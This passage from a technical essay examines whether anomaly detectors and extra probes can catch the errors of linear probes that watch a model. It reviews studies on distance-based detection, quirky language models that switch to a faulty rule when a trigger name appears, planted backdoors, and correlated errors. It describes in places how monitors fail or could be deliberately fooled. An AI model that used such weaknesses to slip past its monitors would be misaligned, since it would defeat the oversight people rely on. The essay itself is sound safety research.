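The argument works only for yes-or-no concepts. If a probe had to identify which of ten rooms a robot was in, a perfect alarm would rule out one room and leave nine. The argument also requires a very accurate detector. The earlier detector flags 80 of the 100 wrong readings among 10,000, along with 495 correct ones. Flipping every flagged reading would correct 80 errors and create 495, so the number of wrong readings would rise from 100 to 515. The same detector could still be useful for triggering a fallback, because only 20 wrong readings would get through.

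Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *CheXbreak*, tried flipping the likely errors of ten leading models that look for diseases in chest X-rays. They trained a second classifier to predict which of a model's yes-or-no findings were wrong, using the model's output and facts about the patient such as age. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, this error detector had an average AUROC of 0.961. Flipping the findings most likely to be wrong raised F1 by only 0.008. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive findings that are right. One of their conditions for flipping is that more than half of the flagged findings are wrong, which even a detector with a high AUROC can fail to meet when errors are rare.

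### What a detector can do if it may raise false alarms

Suppose the company accepts false alarms but no missed failures. The detector then only has to recognise some situations in which the reading is certain to be right, and raise an alarm in all the others. For example, a guard might inspect the vault every morning, and sensors might record whether the door has since opened or the walls or floor have shaken. If none of this has happened, and the sensors work, the vault is still intact. The detector could then let "intact" readings through without recognising an intact vault on camera.

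Dalrymple and colleagues call conditions like this one "conservative", meaning that they are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a check reduces efficiency rather than assurance, a point *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* makes about checkers that sometimes reject correct work.

The sceptic can point out that the probe adds nothing to the sensors in this example. More generally, a detector that never misses a failure turns the probe into one that is always right when it answers. The company would then have solved the original problem for some inputs, and the value of that depends on how many inputs are covered and which ones. If the building is quiet 95% of the time, the probe could cover that 95% and still give no answer during the other 5%, when the planner's robots are drilling next to the vault and the planner may need the reading most.

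Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that false alarms help much less when someone deliberately alters the inputs. He considers an attacker who can move an ordinary input x by any distance up to ε. A classifier with a detector counts as robust on x if it reads x correctly without an alarm and, for each altered version, either reads it correctly or raises an alarm.

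From this, Tramèr builds a classifier that never raises an alarm and withstands changes of up to ε/2. If an altered input sets off no alarm, the new classifier keeps the original classifier's reading. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the altered input for a point that sets off no alarm, and uses the reading there. Such a point must exist, because x is one. Any point the search finds is at most ε from x, so its reading must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

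The search would take far too long in practice, but researchers can use the theorem to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

The theorem does not rule out a useful detector, because it counts an alarm on an unaltered input as an error. If a detector raises false alarms on 30% of ordinary readings, the theorem guarantees only a classifier that may be wrong at least 30% of the time, and it would not be surprising if one could be built. The theorem also covers only changes of limited size, so it has little bearing on those that alter the activations a great deal.

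### The regress and the simpler checker

Another objection is that the detector may itself be unreliable. Engineers fit it to a trusted set, so it may stop working when conditions change, just as the probe may. A second detector could check the first, but it would also need a trusted set, so engineers might keep adding detectors without ever reaching one they can rely on.

Engineers reply that each checker can be simpler than the thing it checks. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes layers of increasingly simple guards, ending in components that engineers can assure by conventional means. The Simplex architecture relies on the same idea. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of the guards in its worked example, because learned guards might be impossible to verify and a guard needs more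 assurance than the learned sensor it protects. According to *GURU*, the US nuclear regulator also expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check a mathematical proof even if the proof was extremely hard to find.

The box detector is simple enough that engineers could easily prove its code correct, so the code would not need a further checker. But that proof would establish only that the activations lie inside the box when no alarm sounds. The detector is useful only if the probe also reads correctly inside the box, and the company needs separate evidence for that because inspecting the code cannot show it.

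*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* describes a case where a simple checker does better. An AI writes a program that generates the shape of a wing spar, the main beam in an aircraft's wing, and a conventional program measures the shape. A shape that passes meets the written geometric requirements, but a person still judges whether the part is adequate in other respects. The vault company has no such written requirements for "intact".

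Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards often have this problem. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) describes a guard that checks a self-driving car's decisions. Engineers can build the guard by traditional methods and assure it to a high standard, but it checks each decision against a picture of the road built by a learned perception system. If that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the guard may approve a route that hits her.

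One solution is to give the guard its own simple sensor. Automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, can work with radar and a few laws of motion. Engineers can assure it for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it is crude, and can brake for no reason or so hard that another car hits the vehicle from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a learned safety system between the main driving system and the emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the safety system might treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes early. Nobody can fully assure this middle layer, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency brake acts.

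An uncertified failure detector could play the same limited role. If a mechanical stop prevents the drill from ever reaching the vault wall, the detector only has to make the planner run into the stop less often. Without such a stop, safety depends on the detector, and the company has to answer the sceptic's objection.

It also matters whether the detector uses information that the probe doesn't. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns about guards and sensors that rely on similar input data, and an activation detector uses the same vector as the probe.

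### Unusual inputs and wrong readings

Whether familiar activations give correct readings is a question for experiments. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested a version of it on image classifiers. They distinguish an out-of-distribution input, which differs from the training data, from an "out-of-model-scope" input, which the model gets wrong. The scope of a model f is

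D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others.

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance raises the same alarms for two vault probes that use the same activations, because its formula does not include the probe's weights. The probes may be wrong in different situations, in which case the detector can't be perfect for both. If the company replaces its probe every month, as the aviation standard might seem to allow, it has to test the detector again each time.

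Guérin and colleagues also argue that "out of distribution" has no clear meaning. They brightened a set of photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs differ from the training data, but the classifier still gets four out of five right, so a detector that rejected them all would raise mostly false alarms.

One study simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs to find out how much a better detector could help. It mixed ordinary test images with unusual ones in 54 combinations of data and network, and used the known source of each image to reject all the unusual ones and accept all the others. In most of the 18 combinations where the unusual images showed things the classifier had no category for, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also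 made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or pixelated, or when an attacker had altered them.

The exact percentages depend on how many of the images are unusual. But the vault probe's case is closer to that of the blurred and brightened images, where the results were worse, because a vault in strange lighting still has a correct reading.

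Real detectors did worse than the simulated one. Across the 54 combinations, a box detector caught 75% of errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Misclassified images in its training data had stretched the boxes, and it caught 77% of errors after Guérin and colleagues removed them. The vault company could clean its trusted set in the same way. But if its detector also caught only 77% of wrong readings, and the other figures in the earlier calculation stayed the same, the chance of keeping the vault intact over a thousand steps would be about 79% instead of 95%.

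Some later work has adopted the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly test detectors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a real system receives both.

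Many detectors also remain poor at recognising unusual inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested four scores computed from the outputs of 14 image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted between 45% and 86% of the unusual images in the ImageNet-OOD collection. Such detectors also miss the errors a model makes on familiar inputs.

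### What certifying a probe would take

Certifying the probe runs into some of the same problems. The company would need a definition of "intact" to compare the readings with. It might define the building as intact if no wall has a hole wider than one centimetre, the lock is undamaged, and everything on the inventory is inside. The company would still need the probe, because the cameras can't measure every hole, but engineers could use the definition to label every state in a simulation of the building.

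Even this definition leaves cases open, such as a vault with a deep scratch or one whose contents a guard has removed for cleaning. More important concepts are vaguer still. Dalrymple and colleagues give "harm" as an example, since people sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

With a definition in hand, engineers could try to verify the probe over a whole region of activation space. Half of this is easy for a linear probe. Suppose it has weights 2 and −1 and an offset of 3, and that the first activation lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 4. The lowest possible score comes from the smallest first activation and the largest second one:

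2 × 1 − 4 + 3 = 1

Every point in the box therefore reads "intact". A probe with thousands of weights needs only a few thousand such multiplications.

The hard half is proving that no breached vault can produce activations inside the box. The engineers would have to trace every possible breach through the cameras and the network. Bloomfield and Rushby note that formal methods can verify small networks but not ones as large as those that matter here, which also lack formal specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. At that level, the engineers know how much of the space of possibilities is still uncovered. Testing a probe on a set of recordings ranks near the bottom of the scale.

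Engineers can also test what causes the probe's readings. They could remove the contents and leave the door closed, which should change the reading, or repaint the door, which should not. Wang, Wei and colleagues intervened on text in a similar way, using harmless rewrites that replaced bombs with bread. Engineers could also move the activations inside the world model along w and let the model continue its prediction. If that direction represents the state of the vault, the model should now predict a lower weight on the plate. If only the predicted picture of the door changes, the probe has probably learned to detect the door.

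These tests could expose the closed-door probe, which even a perfect mechanistic detector would miss. But they depend on the definition too, because engineers have to know which changes affect "intact". They also cover only the changes somebody thought to try.

The company could avoid some of this by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even when they can't define correctness for its object detector. The vault company could require robots to stay at least a metre from the vault wall and the door to stay locked unless a guard opens it. Position sensors and the lock can check both conditions without a probe. These rules protect the vault from the planner's robots but not from a thief, and they rule out any maintenance on the vault.

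### The certificates that can be obtained

Defenders of runtime detection argue that it is unfair to compare a real detector with a certificate nobody can produce. In practice, engineers can offer a measured error rate over a stated set of inputs. That rate also comes from labelled examples, and it does not apply to inputs outside that set.

Such a certificate therefore also needs a runtime check, and a box detector can provide one if the stated set is a box in activation space. But the measured rate would still be an average over the test examples, and a planner might favour the part of the box where the probe is worst.

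Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to concentrate on what they can achieve. In their work on the dependability perspective, they describe proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues for assuring the safe use of AI rather than trying to make the AI itself safe. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to their approach. They also doubt that tests alone can give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

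If the company has to rely on tests, it can compare the two approaches by how many recordings each requires. Without a detector, the probe must be wrong no more than about once in 19,000 steps to match the safety of the company's main example. To show this with 95% confidence, the probe would have to read about 57,000 independent labelled recordings without error.

With a detector that catches 95% of errors, the probe is allowed to be wrong once in 1,000 steps. To establish that catch rate with 95% confidence, the company needs the detector to flag 59 wrong readings out of 59. A probe with that error rate produces 59 wrong readings in about 59,000 recordings, so adding the detector doesn't reduce the number of recordings needed. The company could instead stage break-ins designed to fool the probe, but it would then know the detector's catch rate only for the kinds of break-in its engineers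 had thought of.

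## Do wrong readings come with unusual activations?

Staged break-ins would let the company measure its detector's catch rate. If the detector measures distance from the trusted set, that rate depends on how often wrong readings come with unusual activations. There are four cases.

| | Usual activations | Unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading is correct** | No alarm, and the planner carries on | False alarm |
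| **Reading is wrong** | Missed failure | The fallback takes over |

The detector misses a wrong reading if the activations are usual. Suppose a thief tunnels in and the activations stay in the middle of the trusted range. To catch this reading, the company would have to lower the threshold so far that the alarm would also sound on a large share of ordinary readings.

In the company's main example, the detector catches 95% of wrong readings and raises an alarm on 2% of all steps. For a distance measure to do this, wrong readings would have to cross the threshold about 50 times as often as correct ones. If the distances for both kinds of reading follow normal curves of equal width, the detector needs an AUROC of about 0.996. With an AUROC of 0.5, it would catch 2% of wrong readings at the same alarm rate.

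### Testing probes on less familiar data

Stacey and colleagues trained every probe to detect whether the answer a language model has just given is correct. Their ProbeDrift tests use three datasets with short answers (2.1 words on average), such as trivia, and three with longer answers (37.5 words on average), such as news summaries. The researchers trained each probe on 1,800 examples and varied the source of those examples while keeping the test questions the same.

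Each probe gives every answer an uncertainty score. To grade the scores, the researchers discard the most uncertain answer, then the next most uncertain, and so on, and track the average correctness of the answers that remain. Good scores remove the wrong answers first, so the average rises quickly. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, compares the area under this curve with two others:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

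A_random is the area when removing answers in random order, and A_perfect is the area when removing the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, and removing them in order of the probe's scores takes out a wrong one first, then a right one, then the other wrong one. The fraction of remaining answers that are right is 1/2 at the start, then 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.67. A perfect order would give 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, which averages 0.79. A random order would average 0.5. The PRR is therefore 0.17/0.29, or about 0.57.

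The table shows the results for a probe that uses the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a small neural network.

| Source of the training examples | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same collection as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other collections, from the same task and others | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other collection, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several collections, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
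| One collection, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the PRR falls from 0.63 on familiar data to between 0.26 and 0.46 on unfamiliar data. On a second model, Gemma-2-9B, it falls from 0.58 to between 0.11 and 0.35. Stacey and colleagues ordered the settings by increasing shift, but the Llama probe did better after training on several datasets from a different task than after training on one dataset from the same task. The variety of the training examples may matter as well as their similarity to the test data.

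Developers could not have identified the fragile probes by testing them on familiar data. A probe on Llama's last layer scored 0.54 on familiar short answers, not far below the middle-layer probe, but between −0.14 and 0.26 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used different parts of the answer showed a similar pattern. Averaged over both models, a probe that used the mean activations of the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that used only the last word-piece scored 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09.

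The results for long answers also depend on how the researchers judge correctness. They mainly use AlignScore, an automatic tool that checks whether an answer is consistent with a reference answer. When GPT-5 labeled the answers instead, for both training and testing, the probe scored 0.69 on familiar medical questions, and 0.31 and 0.46 in two of the unfamiliar settings. Some of the apparent collapse on long answers may therefore come from the labels.

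### When activations change their meaning

To find out why the probes fail, Stacey and colleagues used a simple linear model to reduce the activations to the two combinations of entries that best predict correctness. They then compared the linear model's predictions with the correctness of new answers by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. For trivia questions, the correlation was 0.54 when the linear model was trained on trivia and 0.27 when it was trained on a different task. For medical questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.35 and −0.09.

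Linear probes could do well when trained and tested on the same collection, so the activations still contained the information. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness appears to change from one collection to another.

A distance measure can miss a change of this kind. Let a be an activation vector and c be whether the concept holds. The measure uses only the location of the trusted activations, which depends on p(a), the distribution of activations. The probe's error rate also depends on P(c | a), the probability that the concept holds given those activations. If P(c | a) changes and p(a) does not, the probe makes more mistakes but the distances stay the same.

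Suppose that, in the trusted recordings, a certain pattern of activations occurs with an intact vault 99 times out of 100. The company then installs a new type of lock that thieves can open without leaving a visible mark. The same pattern might now occur with an intact vault only 80 times out of 100. The activations still match those in the trusted recordings, but the error rate the company measured for them no longer applies.

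ProbeDrift also includes probes that score an answer only by how far its activations lie from those of training examples. This is nearly a direct test of whether wrong answers have unusual activations. On familiar short answers from Llama, the basic version had a PRR of 0.30, less than half that of the probe that uses the middle-layer activations directly. A version that adjusts the distance by comparing it with a second reference set reached 0.47. Distance is therefore somewhat predictive of correctness, but much less so than the activations. On unfamiliar short answers, the basic version's PRR ranged from −0.15 to 0.35.

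These figures concern the language model's mistakes, but the vault company needs to detect its probe's mistakes. A language model can give a wrong answer that the probe correctly identifies as wrong. The figures are still relevant to the assumption behind distance measures, that errors happen mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

### Relying less on the probe as distance grows

Stacey and colleagues used their results to design Hybrid Back-Off, a method that combines the probe with the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. If the answer has three word-pieces, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. This signal needs no training on labelled examples, so a change in the training data can't affect it.

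The method first finds the Mahalanobis distance between the new answer's activations and the training examples. It then ranks this distance among the training examples' own distances and scales the rank to a number R between 0 and 1. The two signals receive these weights:

weight of the token probabilities = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise
weight of the probe = 1 − weight of the token probabilities

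The method gives the probe and the token probabilities about equal weight when an answer is closer to the training data than any training example is. At R = 0.2, the token probabilities get 70% of the weight and the probe gets 30%. Once the distance passes the median for the training examples, the probe gets no weight.

On unfamiliar short answers from Llama, the hybrid scored between 0.57 and 0.61, well above the probe's 0.26 to 0.46. On familiar ones, it scored 0.66, slightly better than the probe. But token probabilities alone scored 0.57 in every setting, and the hybrid did no better in three of the four unfamiliar settings. On Gemma, the hybrid and token probabilities also tied in those three settings, at 0.64.

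Because the scores match, nearly every test answer in those settings probably lay beyond the median distance, so the hybrid used only the token probabilities. The distance measure usefully detected the change of collection, but it did not separate right readings from wrong ones within the new collection, where the activations were unusual in both cases. In the vault, such an alarm might sound all night because the detector was trained only on daytime recordings.

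The hybrid also uses only token probabilities for a large share of familiar answers, because half of the training examples lie beyond the median. If the vault company treated every switch to token probabilities as an alarm, its coverage would be only about 50% on an ordinary day.

The hybrid does poorly when its second signal is poor, as it is on long answers. Token probabilities scored −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma on these answers, which is chance or slightly worse. On unfamiliar data, the hybrid scored between −0.01 and 0.03 for Llama and between −0.10 and −0.05 for Gemma. On familiar data, it did worse than the probe alone, scoring 0.20 instead of 0.32 for Llama and 0.03 instead of 0.32 for Gemma. Stacey and colleagues designed the method for short answers and leave long ones to future work.

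The method cannot yet be used as a runtime check. It can rank the distance of a single new input, because it compares that distance only with the training examples. But before combining the probe's score with the token probabilities, it converts each to a rank among all the answers in the test set, so the vault planner would have to wait for the rest of the day's readings before it could judge the first one. Engineers might be able to use ranks from a stored set of past readings instead, but they would need to test whether the results hold up.

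### Language models that switch to a faulty rule

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tested distance measures on language models it trained to behave in two ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The model answers correctly, as far as it can, if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob's rules place any city east of Greenwich in the northern hemisphere and accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

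Mallen and colleagues fit their detector only on easy questions that carry Alice's name. They train a probe at each layer on these questions, join the outputs of all the probes into one vector, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance of this vector from its average on the easy questions. They then test whether the distance separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Hard questions may look unusual even under Alice's name, so the detector has to distinguish a change of rule from a change of difficulty. Its average AUROC was 0.95, and it was almost perfect on most of the arithmetic sets.

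However, a detector could pass this test by picking up the name, because the trusted examples all contained "Alice" and the anomalous ones all contained "Bob". EleutherAI built a harder version with 16 names that prompt correct answers and 16 that prompt the faulty rule. The trusted set uses only four names from the first group, and the test uses twelve other names from each group, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates the faulty rule.

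The original detector did noticeably worse on the harder version. A Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves was the best alternative that scores one input at a time, with an average AUROC of 0.87 on the language model Mistral 7B. A method that could also use the unlabelled test inputs as a group scored 0.94. It finds directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones, so it needs a batch that already contains many anomalies. It could therefore help a company review last month's recordings, but it could not stop the first bad plan.

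The vault company would need an AUROC much higher than 0.87. On the earlier assumption of equal normal curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches about 32% of anomalies when it raises an alarm on 2% of steps. If wrong readings were as easy to detect as Bob's rule, the chance of keeping the vault intact over a thousand steps would be about 50%, compared with 37% with no detector and 95% with the detector in the company's main example.

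EleutherAI also tried to detect a change in the causes of an answer, since a faulty rule should depend on different parts of the network from the correct one. Its method, attribution patching, estimates how much the answer would change if researchers replaced part of the network's activity with something else, such as its average. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution-based detectors consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations, though they did better on a few sets of questions. Functional attribution, the influence method of Keenan and colleagues, later produced stronger results on planted backdoors.

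### Why the same detector works on one model and fails on another

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the harder test on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. On some sets of questions, Llama never properly learned to switch rules, so a detector had little to find. The table omits those sets and gives the average AUROC over all detectors for six sets where both models switched.

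| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |

The population questions ask whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants. Under Bob's rule, the answer is "yes" if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. On Mistral, the detectors usually distinguished this rule from the correct one. On Llama, they averaged 0.494, about chance, and the best reached only 0.581.

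In the population questions, the correct answer is "yes" for all the easy questions under Alice's name and "no" for all the hard ones, so applying a detector trained on the easy questions to the hard ones introduces an extreme and unintended shift. This known flaw can't be the whole explanation, because it was also present for Mistral.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* gives a likely reason. For each layer, the team measured how far apart the activations lie under the two rules:

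S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations under Alice's and Bob's names, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance, the sum of the entries' variances. If every entry has the same variance, a value of 0.01 means the change of rule moves a typical entry by about a tenth of its standard deviation. Llama's values were lower than Mistral's, and the measure explained the Mahalanobis distance results very well.

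Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was a set of science questions whose labels were also extremely imbalanced. Calculating S requires examples of the failure, so a company can't calculate it for a failure it has never encountered. It therefore can't know in advance whether such a failure would move the activations far enough to be detected.

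The size of the change in a model's behaviour is a poor guide to how much its activations change. EleutherAI compared S with the same measure calculated on the models' outputs, and the separation in outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in S. A model can therefore give clearly different answers while its activations change very little. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because Llama had plainly learned to switch rules on some sets where the detectors did not reliably detect the switch, and lowered the project's priority.

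More elaborate detectors didn't solve the problem. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and counted the features that never appeared in the trusted set. On Llama, its results across tasks and layers correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors that work from activations draw the same distinctions. If so, the company would gain little by running several of them together.

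### A switch of rule is only a stand-in for a wrong reading

EleutherAI's experiments with quirky models all detect when a language model switches to a faulty rule. The vault company wants to detect when a probe gives a wrong reading, and either can happen without the other.

Bob's rule often gives the right answer by accident, as it does for Tokyo, which is both east of Greenwich and in the northern hemisphere. In the study by Johnston and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama when both rules gave the same answer, and 0.790 and 0.712 when they gave different answers. The detector flagged Bob's right answers at least as readily as his wrong ones, so it was responding to something about the rule or the name, and hardly at all to the error.

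A probe can also stay correct when the model's answer is wrong. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct answer from activations on prompts naming Alice, then tested them on prompts naming Bob. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer when the model's output followed Bob's rule. On questions harder than those in training, the best method recovered 75% of the difference in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behaviour. A detector that flagged every appearance of Bob would therefore raise many false alarms.

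The reverse also happens. The closed-door probe never switches rules, but it is wrong when a thief tunnels in. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a similar case, in which a model always uses the same faulty mechanism and goes wrong only where people can't check it.

One small EleutherAI experiment did involve real errors, using images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A Mahalanobis distance on the activations detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such changes.

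### How a wrong reading can look normal

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If activations with 3,584 entries are rescaled so that every direction varies independently on the trusted set, with a variance of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of 3,584 squared numbers. If the activations are normally distributed, this sum has a mean of 3,584 and a standard deviation of about 85.

Suppose something moves the activations by 5 standard deviations in a single direction, which could easily be enough to change a probe's reading. On average, this adds 25 to the squared distance, less than a third of its standard deviation. If the company sets its threshold so that 5% of ordinary readings raise an alarm, only about 9% of these shifted readings will raise one. The shift is hard to detect because the squared distance also includes the ordinary variation in thousands of other directions.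 If the activations had just two entries, the squared distance would average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and an extra 25 would be easy to detect.

Engineers could try to solve this by measuring distance in fewer directions, usually those in which the trusted activations vary most. When EleutherAI tried this on Mistral, the average AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.796. This measure ignores movement in the remaining directions, where the trusted activations hardly vary and even a small movement might be a strong warning.

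Distance measures can also miss abnormal activations that lie too close to the average. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, represented 10,000 safe texts as vectors with 1,024 entries and measured how far each lay from the average. Nearly all lay at about the same distance, as theory predicts for long vectors, forming something like a hollow sphere. A detector that flags only large distances would accept a vector in the middle of the sphere, although hardly any safe text lies there. If a fault in the vault's cameras pushed every activation towards its average, the distance would shrink and the detector would raise no alarm. The company could add an alarm for unusually small distances, but that would only help with failures of this kind.

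The network may also remove the difference between two situations before the detector receives the activations. Training encourages a network to keep what it needs for its task, and it may map inputs that differ in other ways to almost the same place. Researchers call this feature collapse. Suppose one of the world model's activations is

a = 5 × (position of the door) + 0.01 × (disturbance of the floor)

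and that a normally varies with a standard deviation of 1. If a tunnel raises the disturbance of the floor from 0 to 10, a changes by only 0.1, far less than it changes on an ordinary day. If no other activation depends on the floor, the tunnel is practically invisible. With a weight of exactly zero, the activations would be identical with and without the tunnel, as they are in the worst case that Mootz and colleagues constructed.

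Feature collapse can even make a dangerous situation look especially familiar. The vault's trusted set contains many quiet days and a few staged break-ins. If the network discards all information about the tunnel, the activations fall among those of the quiet days, where the trusted examples are densest and the company is most confident in the probe.

Fine-tuning may make this worse. Ganguly and colleagues describe earlier research which found that pre-trained language models group texts from the same domain into clean clusters. Fine-tuning for a particular task breaks up these clusters, and unusual inputs can then fall in the gaps between the pieces. Mahalanobis distance from a single mean detects these inputs poorly, because a gap may be closer to the mean than the clusters around it are. Ganguly and colleagues call this the fine-tuning paradox, because training that adapts a model to its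 task damages the structure that a detector relies on. The robotics systems that train a safety classifier and a world model together could face the same trade-off.

Someone who knows how a detector works can also make the activations look normal deliberately.

### Looking at the input through a separate network

*Trust the Typical* uses three separate networks, rather than the model's own activations, to turn each text into vectors, which it compares with those of about 40,000 safe prompts. For each network, it measures where the new text and the safe prompts lie relative to each other's nearest neighbours, for instance whether the new text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt. It raises an alarm if the combination of measurements is rare among safe prompts. Like EleutherAI's detectors, it learns only from normal examples.

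Ganguly and colleagues report that the system caught 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, while flagging 2.0% of the safe ones. The best competing method flagged 75.2% of the safe texts at the same catch rate. On a collection of hate speech, the system flagged 3.5% of the safe texts and the best competing method flagged 61.7%. The OffensEval result is almost exactly what the vault company needs from its failure detector.

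But the task is different, because the detector is meant to find harmful text, which really is rare in its reference set. The safe texts in these tests also come from collections of instructions for assistants, while the harmful ones come from other sources such as social media, so some of the success may reflect differences in style. Style can't explain everything, since the system also rejected 75% fewer harmless prompts than traditional methods on OR-Bench, the collection of alarming but benign requests that caused problems for Tsatsos's probes.

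A probe for harmful requests might read an offensive post correctly, in which case an alarm would be false. It might also misread a polite request that resembles thousands of safe prompts, and the system would probably miss that error. Ganguly and colleagues weren't trying to predict a probe's errors, so the company can't use their catch rate to estimate what share of those errors the system would catch.

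Like a second world model, a separate network could still help with feature collapse, because it might keep information about the floor. But it has no information about what the probe responds to, so a new carpet might set off the alarm as easily as a tunnel. The company would need labelled examples to find out which alarms go with wrong readings.

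## Do different probes make the same mistakes?

A second network helps the vault company only if it is right in cases where the first is wrong, and the same is true of a second probe. A reading has only two possible values, so probes that are all wrong always agree. A detector that raises an alarm whenever several probes disagree therefore misses exactly the cases where all of them are wrong.

How often all the probes are wrong on the same input depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Suppose the company has three probes, each wrong on 2% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of inputs, or 8 in a million. Now suppose instead that all three are wrong together on 0.5% of inputs, which is over 600 times as often. Each probe is still wrong on 2% of inputs overall,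 so testing the probes one at a time gives the same error rates as before.

Adding probes soon stops helping. The table assumes that the errors are independent apart from the shared 0.5%.

| Number of probes | All wrong, per million inputs, if errors are independent | All wrong, per million inputs, if 0.5% of inputs fool every probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 5,226 |
| 3 | 8 | 5,003 |
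| 4 | 0.16 | 5,000 |

Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence when probes share errors. Suppose a guard thinks the vault is as likely to be breached as intact, and the probes make mistakes equally often in both cases. If one probe reads "intact", the chance of a breach is 1 in 50. If three probes do, the chance is about 1 in 118,000 when their errors are independent, but about 1 in 190 when all three are wrong on 0.5% of inputs.

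Errors can also overlap when no input is certain to make every probe wrong. Suppose 10% of inputs are difficult, for example because the lights are off, and each probe is wrong on 20% of the difficult inputs and none of the others. Each probe is again wrong on 2% of all inputs. Even if the probes' errors on difficult inputs are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2³ of all inputs, or 800 in a million. That is 100 times the rate if their errors were independent across all inputs.

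### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced the same question long before probes existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs while it runs. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed.

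*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

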